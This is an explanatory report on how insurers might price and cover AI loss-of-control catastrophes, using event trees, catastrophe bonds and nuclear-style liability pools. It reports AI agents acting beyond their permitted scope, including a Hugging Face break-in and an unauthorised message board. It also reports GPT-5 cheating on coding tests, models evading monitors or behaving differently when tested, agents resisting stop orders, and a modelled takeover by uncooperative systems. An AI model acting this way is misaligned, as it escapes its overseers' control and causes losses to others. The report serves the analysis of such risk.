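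To check that their figures are plausible, they compare them with an earlier experiment, in which a model completed a chain of tampering with its own rewards in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%). They consider their figures not obviously out of line with that result. But 2.5% is 18 times as high, and an insurer that made an error of that size would charge 18 times the right premium or one-eighteenth of it. The simulation could help an insurer decide which controls to ask about, but it could not justify an 88% discount for having all four, even though it produces a reduction of that size.

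### A model with measurable parts

Bouke's model is the most useful of the recent ones for an insurer because a company could record its inputs. It estimates the rate of control incidents, the first number in the event tree, by treating an agent's work as a series of attempts. At each attempt the agent may finish the task, stop safely, act outside its permitted scope with a real effect, or go on to another attempt.

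Call the chances of the first three outcomes *s*, *g* and *e*, and their sum *h*. If they stay constant, the chance that the agent has gone out of scope within *K* attempts is:

F(*K*) = (*e* / *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*]

Suppose an agent has, at each attempt, a 5% chance of finishing, a 4.9% chance of stopping safely and a 0.1% chance of going out of scope. Its chance of going out of scope is 0.9% within 20 attempts and never passes 1%, however long it runs. But if a company runs 100 such agents independently for up to 20 attempts each, the chance that at least one goes out of scope is 59%.

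If one of these agents has an impossible task and never gives up, it can't finish or stop, so *h* is just 0.1%. Its chance of going out of scope is 2% within 20 attempts and 63% within 1,000. The agent is no more likely than before to go out of scope on any one attempt, but that is now the only way the task can end.

This seems close to what happened at OpenAI. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. Six of the 22 incidents in the audit involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its permitted scope. In one of the six, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort, failed because of a misconfiguration, and then tried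 to give up seven more times.

An underwriter can act on this without knowing *e* exactly, by capping the number of attempts, requiring a working way for the agent to stop, and charging more for agents that work unsupervised on problems that may have no solution. Bouke cites a test in which GPT-5 cheated on 54% of a set of contradictory coding tasks, but only 9% when it could flag a task for a human.

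The model also treats *e* as the product of two parts, the chance that the agent tries something forbidden and the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed, so halving either part halves *e*. In one study in the audit, an AI model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so the surroundings stopped half of the attempts. This division is useful for insurance because the deployer controls permissions and network access, and an inspector can check them. The agent's own tendency to try forbidden actions is much harder to inspect.

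The data for a real estimate are missing. Reports of the 22 incidents don't give the number of forbidden attempts before the successful one or the number that safeguards blocked. Bouke also audited 102 published evaluations of agents, and none reported everything that the full model needs. Of these, 79 did not distinguish agents that ran out of attempts from agents that failed. Insurers could fill this gap fairly quickly, at least for the first step, by paying for tests that record these details. The model does not estimate whether an incident then spreads or how much it costs.

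### Test scores as a substitute for claims data

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use test results as they use claims records. In their proposal, expected loss is severity times probability times usage. Insurers would estimate severity from the few incidents with known costs, from similar losses that humans have caused, and from red teaming, in which testers attack a system to see how badly it can fail. They would estimate probability from "performance evaluations", which simulate the system's normal work and count its failures. They would measure usage with data such as how many calls the customer makes to a model, much as some motor insurers record how far a customer drives.

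Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices. The insurer simulates 10,000 invoices, and the agent pays the wrong supplier in three of them. The company handles 200,000 invoices a year, and a wrong payment costs $500 on average to put right. The expected loss is:

0.0003 × 200,000 × $500 = $30,000 a year

With only three failures, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about $6,000 to $88,000. An insurer can work with that range because real claims would start to correct the estimate within months. Tests also have advantages over an industry average because they measure the current version of the customer's own system, with its particular instructions and safeguards.

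An insurer can learn almost nothing about rare disasters from the same tests. If the agent never tried to escape in those 10,000 simulations, its chance of doing so could still be 3 in 10,000 per invoice, or 60 attempts a year at this company. Showing that the company should expect fewer than one attempt in 1,000 years would take about 600 million simulations without an escape attempt, and the agent would have to behave the same way in tests as at work. Red teaming is similarly limited, because it finds only the worst failure the testers managed to provoke, and much worse ones may be possible.

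A failure rate in a test also depends on which situations the testers chose. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends calling such a rate an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, and adjusting it for how often each situation arises in real use. Suppose two agents are each tested on 50 ordinary emails and 50 with hidden malicious instructions. Both fail five tests, but the first agent fails only on ordinary emails and the second only on malicious ones. If 1% of the customer's real emails are malicious, the first agent will fail on 9.9% of all emails and the second on 0.1%. The rarer failures might still cost more, so the insurer has to adjust for severity as well.

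Test scores may be more useful for ranking models than for setting a price. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, gave 13 models 29 tests of three things: motives that conflict with what people want, the ability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three results into a single score, reasoning that a model needs all three to be dangerous. They then put the models through 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful goal while another AI watched for misbehaviour.

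Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match). GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, apparently because it was worse at evading the monitor. An insurer that looked only at ability would have charged the same premium for both.

Insurers have good reasons to use the score cautiously. With only 13 models tested, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. The measured correlation fell to 0.57 when Huang and colleagues compared models scenario by scenario, which is closer to an underwriter's problem because a customer will use a model for a particular job. They also built each scenario from the same qualities that the tests measured, so some agreement was likely. Most of the tested models are at least a generation old. The score could help an insurer sort models into price bands,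 but a model with twice the score is not necessarily twice as likely to cause a real loss.

### Incidents compared with usage

Road safety experts divide deaths by the distance people drive. Trout and colleagues wanted a similar measure for AI, so they compared growth in incidents with growth in usage from 2023 to 2025. Their incident index averages four series: public incident reports, lawsuits, and the figures OpenAI and Anthropic each publish on matters such as banned accounts. Their usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on access to models.

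Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by just over 80% in two years. Trout and colleagues tested how far this depended on their choice of data by removing one or two data series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations.

The direction is probably right, but cutting premiums by 80% would be a mistake. The total number of incidents still rose to almost four times its 2023 level, so an insurer charging a flat fee per company would have been worse off. The index also ignores how serious the incidents were. If the average loss had grown fivefold, the expected loss per unit of use would not have fallen.

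The size of the fall is also less certain than its direction. Public reports fell by 91% relative to business spending, but the only comparison within a single company, between OpenAI's moderation figures and its daily messages, shows a drop of 12.5% from 2024 to 2025. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that three yearly figures cannot establish a trend, that the incident series mix actual harm with harm that companies prevented, and that consumer use dominates the usage data. The series also stops before the 2026 break-ins. It measures how often chatbots and similar products go wrong, and none of its inputs concerns agents that resist being stopped.

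### What forecasters expect

The newest large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which questioned AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one in four chance of coming by 2031.

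Combining the two answers puts the experts' estimate at about 16% by 2031, or roughly 3% a year. This estimate is of limited use to an insurer because the question covers very different losses. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, 50 deaths would cost $500 million, one two-hundredth of $100 billion. Forecasters also expected the event to come most often from errors in infrastructure systems and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems, and many of those events would not be losses of control.

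The survey also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Here the median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

All these answers predate the July break-in at Hugging Face.

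A different panel gave much higher figures. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Asked to assume that organisations and governments took no new AI-specific precautions, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, hacking and spreading themselves.

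The Delphi panel gave a single category of risk a higher chance than the other survey's experts gave to all AI-driven events together over a similar period, even though the panel's threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. The surveys are not strictly comparable, because the Delphi panel also counted intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms, and its figures are averages instead of medians. Still, an insurer would set a very different price depending on which survey it used. Saeri and colleagues warn that their numbers summarise belief and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies".

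Discussion does not reliably close such gaps. In an older study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger discussed it together. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, more than 160 times lower.

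Past accuracy does not settle which group to believe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, and 38 of its short-term questions had been resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. Both groups had expected slower progress in AI than occurred. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models later reached on three well-known tests, while the superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%. These results are a reason to doubt the forecasts that expect the slowest progress in AI capability, but they are not evidence about how often capable systems cause disasters.

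Insurers could get more useful forecasts by asking about the exact event a policy would cover. They could ask, for example, whether any model from a named list will still be acting 24 hours after a stop order, and cause more than $5 million of loss, before the end of 2027. They would learn within about a year which forecasters had been right, and after several rounds they would have some evidence about whose estimates to trust for events of this kind.

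### Will oversight keep up?

Part of the disagreement is about whether people will be able to supervise AI systems that increasingly build their own successors. EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* models this question mathematically. It divides the AI labour used to build new AI systems into two pools. Cooperative work produces successors that are easier to oversee, and uncooperative work produces ones that are harder to oversee. Each pool tends to reproduce itself, but some cooperative work accidentally creates uncooperative systems, which the researchers call leakage. People and cooperative AI systems find and correct some of the uncooperative behaviour.

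Under the researchers' central assumptions, uncooperative work settles at about 25% of all work, well above the 10% where they say high risk begins. Halving the leakage brings the share just below 10%, while more leakage pushes the outcome towards a takeover by uncooperative systems. The researchers consider both good and bad outcomes plausible. They acknowledge that their model treats all misbehaviour as self-reproducing, which is not true today and makes the results look worse.

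This model describes strict loss of control better than any chain of break-ins does, but an insurer cannot use it to estimate the annual chance of a claim or its cost. In most of the simulated failures, control also fades gradually, so there is no date on which an insured event occurs. Each simulated future that goes well has a counterpart that goes badly with almost the same amount of visible misbehaviour, so an insurer that checked misbehaviour rates at each renewal could not count on seeing the difference. The best practical idea from the model is to re-examine old AI systems with newer tests. That would show how much misbehaviour the original tests had missed, which could help an insurer decide how far to trust this year's scores.

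### Asking insurers to cost a disaster that has not happened

The size of a loss is easier to estimate than its chance, because the damage may look familiar even if the cause is new. A hospital that loses its records has much the same costs whether a criminal or an AI agent deleted them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) treats frequency and size separately, using a standard insurance model in which events occur at random and each causes a loss of random size. An insurer can therefore improve its estimate of size while knowing little about frequency.

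Each year, the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings it damages.

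Each insurer then searches its policies for customers who would have a claim, adds up the losses, and works out how much it would pay and how much the government would pay under the terrorism programme. An outside organisation combines the results and passes them to the Treasury without naming the insurers. In one modelled attack, on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. Carpenter and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 700 participating companies in 2017, compared with 57 in a Lloyd's scenario exercise in 2023. They put the cost of the whole terrorism programme at $4 million to $7 million a year.

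They propose the same exercise for AI. A scenario might say that a faulty update to a widely used model causes agents at 2,000 companies to make unauthorised payments for six hours before anyone stops them. To estimate what it would owe, an insurer would have to find out which of its customers use the model, whether their policies would cover the losses, and whether the payments count as one event or thousands. Many insurers could not do that today, and discovering the gaps in their information would be useful even if the final estimate were inaccurate. An insurer that found it would owe $3 billion could reduce its policy limits before such an event happened.

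The exercise shares some weaknesses with the terrorism version. If many insurers rely on the same modelling firm, one mistake by that firm may appear in hundreds of answers. Insurers also count only the losses that their policies cover, so a scenario with wide exclusions could show small insured losses while doing enormous damage to everyone else. AI adds the problem of silent coverage, because two insurers with the same policy wording may disagree about whether it covers a loss.

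Carpenter and colleagues also hope that underwriting will calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. That does not follow from the method, because an insurer can estimate the losses from a far-fetched scenario as easily as from a likely one. The Treasury asks what an attack would cost if it happened. To set a premium, someone still has to estimate how likely the attack is.

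### A shared record of incidents

More data on near misses would help insurers estimate the chance of a loss. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on the confidential reporting system in American aviation. CSIS considers this the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on, because insurers need data on how often losses happen and how large they are to set any price.

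The details in each report would matter as much as the number of reports the database receives. Aviation experts can compare incidents with the number of flights, and AI incidents need a similar denominator. Bouke's audit suggests recording how many attempts the agent made, how many forbidden ones the safeguards blocked, whether it could have completed the task within its permissions, and whether it had a working way to stop. Insurers would also need to know what incidents cost. Trout and colleagues note that public databases rarely include exact costs, so insurers would have to add figures from their own claims.

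In the event tree, a single developer with four incidents a year needed 75 years to show that fewer than 1 in 100 of them spread. A database that received 300 comparable reports a year could show this in one year if none of the incidents spread. With the other two numbers unchanged, the chance of a $1 billion loss would then be at most about 4 in 10,000 a year, and an insurer might reasonably offer a small part of the cover for such a loss. But that upper bound would apply only to models like those in the reports, and the cost of an incident that does spread would still be a guess.

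## Turning an estimate into a premium

After estimating how likely a loss is and how large it might be, an insurer still has to set a price. The furniture maker's policy had an expected loss of $5,000 and a premium of $8,000. For loss-of-control cover the gap can be far wider, and most of it depends on the return investors require for risking their money, not on how careful the developer is.

### The parts of a premium

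A premium has four main parts:

premium = expected loss + expenses + cost of capital + uncertainty charge

Expenses include paying brokers and claims staff and, for AI, testing the customer's systems. The insurer can keep its capital in safe investments, but its owners may lose it to a claim, so they want a higher return than those investments pay. Customers pay the difference through their premiums. The uncertainty charge allows for the estimate being wrong.

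Take the company whose invoice-paying agent had an expected loss of $30,000 a year. Suppose the insurer has thousands of similar policies and needs only $100,000 of extra capital for this one, at a cost of 8% a year. With $12,000 of expenses and an uncertainty charge of a quarter of the expected loss, the premium is:

$30,000 + $12,000 + $8,000 + $7,500 = $57,500

Expected loss makes up about half of the premium. If better controls halved the agent's errors and the uncertainty charge fell in proportion, the premium would drop by about a third.

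Trout and colleagues suggest a different formula, which they call schematic. It multiplies the expected loss by factors for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of accumulation, then divides by one minus the profit margin. If the other factors stay the same, a tenfold rise in the probability of a loss multiplies the premium by ten. That is a fair approximation for frequent, modest losses like wrong payments, but it works badly for a rare and enormous loss, because the insurer needs capital to cover it however unlikely it is.

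### What underwriters charge for not knowing

Economists use the word "ambiguity" for uncertainty about a probability itself. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, measured how much insurance professionals charge for it. They asked underwriters to price cover for an underground chemical tank with a 1% chance of a leak costing $1 million. The expected loss was $10,000 in every version, and the underwriters were supposed to leave out expenses and profit. Their average answers imply these premiums:

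| What the experts agree on | Premium |
| --- | --- |
| Both the chance and the cost | $17,500 |
| The chance only | $24,400 |
| The cost only | $27,000 |
| Neither | $32,300 |

Uncertainty about both raised the price by 85%. Loss-of-control cover belongs in the bottom row, and AI experts disagree much more than the experts in most of these surveys.

A separate survey of actuaries produced a more worrying result for AI. The actuaries priced a warranty on 100,000 computers, each with a 1% chance of needing a $100 repair, so the expected loss was $100,000. If the computers failed independently, the median premium rose from about $105,000 to $200,000 when the 1% figure was disputed. If either all of them failed or none did, it rose from about $122,000 to $1.1 million. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version, but the difference is very large, and a faulty AI model could also fail for all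 its users at once.

The loadings can also compound. One actuary in the survey multiplied an expected loss of $35,000 by 1.25 and labelled the increase a confidence factor. An underwriter who did not know this might add another margin, and a reinsurer might add a third. If all three added 50%, the final price would be 3.4 times the expected loss. Kunreuther and colleagues suggested that actuaries disclose their adjustments so that underwriters don't repeat them.

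The researchers surveyed reinsurers, but only 9% answered, so they also interviewed some. Reinsurers said they would probably still sell cover if experts disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar, perhaps at a higher price. But they tended to refuse at any price if they suspected someone was withholding important information from them. A frontier developer that withholds the evidence behind its risk report may therefore be unable to buy cover.

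Later work found a smaller effect. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurance professionals to price flood, hurricane and fire cover for homes, with $100,000 at stake in each. Some participants learned that two modelling firms both put the chance of damage at 1%. Others learned that both firms gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or that one firm said 0.5% and the other 2%. For a one-year policy, average premiums were 25% higher when both firms gave the range than when both said 1%, and 30% higher when the firms disagreed.

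Averaging may explain part of that increase. The midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer that averaged the two figures would charge 25% more even if it didn't dislike ambiguity. Cabantous and colleagues subtracted the averaged expected loss and still found a significant charge, but their accepted manuscript puts that average at $1,125. It should be $1,250, which is 1.25% of $100,000, so the check was too lenient. The medians are better evidence because they rose by 50% to 92.5%, more than averaging alone would explain.

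Better training would probably not remove the charge. In *Risk Experts Are Just As Afraid of the Unknown As Everyone Else*, Bosetti describes an experiment with 84 professional actuaries and 125 students. The actuaries handled complicated probabilities better than the students but avoided unknown ones just as much, which suggests a preference rather than a mistake in calculation. Insurers also have a business reason for the charge. *Ambiguity and insurance*, a working paper from the London School of Economics, models an insurer that must keep its chance of ruin low. The more ambiguous its policies are, the more capital it generally needs, and its customers pay for that capital.

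### How a catastrophe bond works

Insurers can also get capital from investors outside the insurance industry. Suppose a frontier developer wants $100 million of cover for three years. A company set up for the purpose sells $100 million of bonds and puts the money in safe assets as collateral. The developer pays the company a yearly fee called the spread. Investors receive the spread plus whatever the collateral earns. If the trigger is met, the company pays the developer from the collateral, and investors lose some or all of their principal. Otherwise they get it back after three years.

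The bond's main attraction for victims is that its collateral is set aside before the disaster, so they can be paid even if the insurer or the developer can't pay afterward. But the bond never pays more than that collateral.

Investors held $65.6 billion of catastrophe bonds at the end of June 2026, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). (Artemis is a trade publication, and ILS stands for insurance-linked securities, a category that includes catastrophe bonds.) Most of these bonds cover storms and earthquakes. Traders compare their prices using the multiple, which is the spread divided by the expected loss. Bonds sold in the second quarter had an average spread of 6.63% and a multiple of 2.29, so investors received 3.74 percentage points more than they expected to lose.

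### The price of an AI catastrophe bond

Reti and Weil have worked out what such bonds might cost AI developers. They assume an expected loss of 2% of the collateral each year and a multiple of 4 to 6, because investors charge more for risks they don't understand. They then add the two:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil call this a floor and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

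Reti and Weil's formula differs from market practice because it adds the expected loss a second time. They take their usual range of multiples, 2 to 5, from Artemis data. Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and ILS average multiple by year* defines the multiple as the spread investors receive divided by the expected loss, so the multiple already includes the expected loss.

| | Reti and Weil's formula | Market definition |
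| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation | 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% | (4 to 6) × 2% |
| Yearly payment | 10% to 14% | 8% to 12% |
| Cover that $50 million a year supports | $357 million to $500 million | $417 million to $625 million |

The error makes the cover look more expensive than the paper's own assumptions imply. In market terms, the paper proposes a multiple of 5 to 7, close to what investors recently charged for a similar risk.

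That risk is cyberattacks. The insurer Beazley's 2024 cyber bonds had an average expected loss of 1.15% and a spread of 12.25%, according to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*. Its next issue, sold in late 2025, had an expected loss of 1.39% and a spread of 8.83%, and the average multiple of spread to expected loss fell from 10.71 to 6.84. The rating agency AM Best, quoted in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*, doubts that the extra charge for novelty has disappeared, since property bonds averaged a multiple of 2.97 in 2025. The main market for cyber bonds had reached only $1.235 billion by the end of that year. An AI bond market of $3 billion to $5 billion would be several times as large and would rely on much weaker models.

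The expected loss of 2% has less support than the multiple. Reti and Weil present it as an estimate and do not derive it from incidents, forecasts or a model. It is typical of existing bonds, since 71% of those sold in the second quarter of 2026, by value, had an expected loss between 1% and 3%. But the sponsor of a hurricane bond can adjust the trigger until a storm model produces an expected loss of 2%, and nobody has an equivalent model for AI.

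The choice of 2% has a large effect on the amount of cover. Even if investors agreed that the expected loss was only 0.2%, they would still want a minimum return. The lowest spread on any bond in the second quarter was 1.95%, and at that rate $50 million a year would support about $2.6 billion of cover. The riskiest bond had an expected loss of 13.09% and paid 26%, and at that rate the same money would support only about $190 million.

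Even the middle of that range is small for a frontier developer. At Reti and Weil's prices, each company's $10 million would buy $71 million to $100 million of cover, while Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

Reti and Weil argue that the bonds would be informative even if nobody bought them, because weak demand would suggest that the danger is greater than developers or regulators assume. But the experiments on ambiguity suggest that investors might refuse to buy them even if they thought a disaster quite unlikely, because they have no way to check the estimate.

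### Why a tenfold change in risk barely moves the price

Suppose an investor or insurer sets aside the full $1 billion for a $1 billion layer of loss-of-control cover, and that any covered event uses up the whole layer. The capital costs 8% a year on top of what it earns in safe assets. Leaving out expenses and any separate uncertainty charge, the price is:

| Annual chance of a loss | Expected loss | Cost of capital | Price |
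| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $1 million | $80 million | $81 million |
| 1% | $10 million | $80 million | $90 million |

A developer that is ten times as likely to cause a disaster pays a premium only 11% higher, which weakens the common claim that insurance premiums will reward safer developers. The safer developer's $9 million discount matches the fall in the insurer's expected payout, but it doesn't account for any harm above the policy's limit.

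Changes in investors' mood can also outweigh the reward for safety. If the cost of capital rose from 8% to 9%, the price would rise by $10 million. A tenfold improvement in safety would save less than that. Similarly, the spread on Beazley's bonds fell by 3.4 points even though their expected loss had risen.

The 8% is an assumption, but it is realistic for an unfamiliar risk, since Beazley's latest bonds paid about 7.4 points more than their expected loss. At the 3.74 points that investors now accept on the average catastrophe bond, the price would rise 23%, from about $38 million to $47 million.

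Real markets may reward safety somewhat more than this. Bodoff and Gan (2013), in *An Analysis of the Market Price of Cat Bonds*, first expected spreads to equal the expected loss plus a fixed return on capital, as in the table. Data on 115 bonds issued between 1998 and 2008 did not fit that rule. For American windstorms, the spread was closer to:

3.33% + 2.40 × expected loss

On a $1 billion layer, this gives a premium of about $36 million at a 0.1% risk and $57 million at 1%, which is still a small increase (60%) for ten times the risk. The safer sponsor would save $21.6 million, compared with a $9 million difference in expected loss. Bodoff and Gan suspect that investors multiply the expected loss because they do not fully trust the estimate. They would trust an estimate for AI even less.

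Pooling would strengthen the incentive further. If the insurer could use the same capital for many unrelated risks and needed only $100 million extra for this layer, the price would double from $9 million to $18 million. Pooling works only if the losses rarely happen together. Premiums can therefore give a company a good reason to stop its agents paying the wrong suppliers, but they give a frontier developer much less reason to prevent a catastrophe.

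### When AI shares fall in the same disaster

Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes do not usually bring down the stock market. Reti and Weil concede that catastrophe bonds for AI would lack this advantage. An AI disaster large enough to trigger one would probably also cause AI shares to fall, so investors holding both would lose on both.

Bond prices show that investors charge more to cover losses that coincide. In Bodoff and Gan's data, the fixed part of the spread was 3.33% for American wind and 3.78% for Californian earthquakes, which make up much of the market, but only 1.61% for European wind and 2.28% for Japanese earthquakes, which help investors spread their risk. If the link with AI shares raised the cost of capital to 12%, the $1 billion layer would cost $130 million at a 1% risk and $121 million at 0.1%, so cutting the risk tenfold would lower the price by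 only 7%.

Reti and Weil reply that investors could combine the bonds with bets against technology shares, which would pay off in the same disaster. This could work but would be expensive. An investor with $100 million of bonds who expected AI shares to fall by 40% in the disaster would have to bet against $250 million of those shares to cover a total loss. If the shares instead rose by 10% in a quiet year, the bet would lose $25 million, about twice the income from the bonds. Options could cap that loss, but they also cost money. The most natural buyers of the bonds are funds that already bet against AI companies and would welcome the income, but there may not be many.

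The fall in shares should not stop the bond from paying, because its collateral is in safe assets. In this respect a bond is better for victims than a policy from an insurer that owns AI shares.

### The Catastrophic Risk Index

To make premiums depend more on safety, Reti and Weil propose a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices and controls. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that moved with its score, much as a company's credit rating affects its borrowing costs. They expect an industry group or a standards body to build the index from the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. (Reti's start-up measures AI risk, so it could benefit from demand for such an index.)

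The surcharge alone would have little effect. Suppose the safest developer paid an annual premium of 10% of its cover and the most dangerous paid 14%. On $100 million of cover, the difference would be $4 million a year, whereas frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, according to Reti and Weil.

The index could do more by making investors less wary. If investors accepted 6% instead of 8% on the $1 billion layer because of the index, the developer would save $20 million a year, over twice what it would save by cutting its risk tenfold. Cyber bonds offer some evidence for this effect. AM Best thinks their multiples may have fallen because Beazley and Chubb were open with investors about their models and the risks they had insured. But the lower rate rewards a developer for showing that it is safe, which is valuable only if the index measures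 real safety rather than good presentation.

Older insurance markets have working scores for risk. American property insurers, for example, use a schedule that rates each community's fire protection from 0 to 105.5 points, based on factors such as water supply and fire crews. Trout and colleagues want a similar score for AI agents, covering safeguards, monitoring, stress tests and governance. They also note that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections.

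The fire score is a weak precedent for catastrophes, because insurers can compare it with thousands of real fires. The nuclear discount is a closer precedent, but it would be hard to copy. A 40% discount on the $90 million premium would be worth $36 million, while even perfect safety would save the insurer only $10 million in expected claims. The other $26 million would have to come from a lower cost of capital.

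Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later failed, and the banks selling those securities had paid for the ratings. An AI index would have the same conflict of interest if developers paid for it. Its scores could also be misleading if models detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

Reti and Weil propose starting with small, individually negotiated bonds and letting the market grow as investors come to trust the index. They would also require outside audits and publication of the main risk measures, so that investors could form their own view. These steps are sensible, but an index of five developers cannot be tested against disasters that have not happened. Its operators could at least check whether developers with better scores had fewer control incidents relative to how much they used their models.

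### Adverse selection

An insurer that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones has to charge them the same, and the careful ones may leave.

The high cost of capital makes this less of a problem when the risks are small. Suppose the insurer has one customer with a 0.1% risk and another with a 1% risk, and charges both the average of $85.5 million. The safer customer overpays by $4.5 million, or less than 6%, and might well stay. But if the second customer's risk is really 10%, its fair price is $180 million and the average is $130.5 million, so the safer customer overpays by almost $50 million. If it leaves, the insurer will be charging the riskier customer almost $50 million too little.

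Trout and colleagues propose that insurers learn more before selling a policy, through tests and usage data, and offer meaningfully lower premiums to customers that give testers deeper access. A careful company would have good reason to accept, so an insurer could take a refusal as a sign that the company may be less careful. This approach is more realistic for a business that uses an AI agent to handle invoices than for a frontier developer, whose most important evidence may be a trade secret.

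A regulator could also make cover compulsory, as Reti and Weil suggest, possibly as a condition of a licence. Careful developers could not then drop their cover, but they would still subsidise careless ones unless the insurer could tell them apart.

### Moral hazard

The lower a policy's limit is relative to the possible damage, the less the insurance weakens a customer's reasons for caution. If an escaped agent did $30 billion of damage, a rich developer with $1 billion of cover would still owe $29 billion, so the insurance would barely reduce its reasons for caution. If the agent did $800 million of damage, the policy could cover all of it.

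Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists several ways insurers can counter this. They can make the customer pay part of each loss, inspect its operations, require particular safeguards, refuse claims when it has broken the policy's terms, and fund safety research. Trout asks whether these efforts prevent more harm than the insurance encourages, and cites examples on both sides. The failures include insurers that underpriced risks to win customers and others that encouraged box-ticking.

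Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, argues that insurance can help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers. Customers can stop buying a product that harms them, but other people can't put that pressure on the developer. Insurance also barely weakens the incentives of a judgment-proof developer, which couldn't pay the full damages anyway, and it gives an insurer a financial reason to prevent losses. The argument is reasonable, but it requires an insurer that inspects the developer and has enough money at stake to make inspection worthwhile.

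Catastrophe bonds are weaker in this respect. Their investors are often funds with small shares in many bonds, so none has much reason to send engineers to a developer's offices. The developer could also train a far more dangerous model after selling a three-year bond. Reti and Weil's floating surcharge would deal with part of this if someone updated the score whenever the developer released a new model or started using one internally. The bond would also need to let investors suspend cover for a model that nobody had assessed.

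Trout does not expect the market to produce close supervision by itself, and recommends that governments require developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Under this proposal, a developer could not use a captive, an insurer it owns, because it would then be inspecting itself.

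## Mutual and government cover for losses beyond private insurers

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because insurers would not sell them enough cover. In response, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which combined private insurance with government cover and capped the industry's liability. Most plans for insuring AI catastrophes borrow from it. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025), for example, proposes compulsory private cover, an industry pool and federal reinsurance for the largest losses.

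### How American nuclear power pays for accidents

The amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Amount | Who pays | When they pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private insurance | First $500 million per site | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | After a claim, from premiums averaging $1.1 million a year for a one-reactor site |
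| Industry assessment | Next $15.8 billion | The owners of 95 reactors, up to $165.9 million per reactor | After an accident, at most $24.7 million per reactor each year |
| Congress | No fixed amount | Whoever Congress chooses | If Congress votes for it |

Reactor owners promise to fund the second layer if an accident happens, but they don't set the money aside in advance. If an accident did $5 billion of damage, the private insurers would pay $500 million and the owners would pay about $47 million for each reactor, spread over two years. Collecting the whole layer would take almost seven years, so victims might have to wait.

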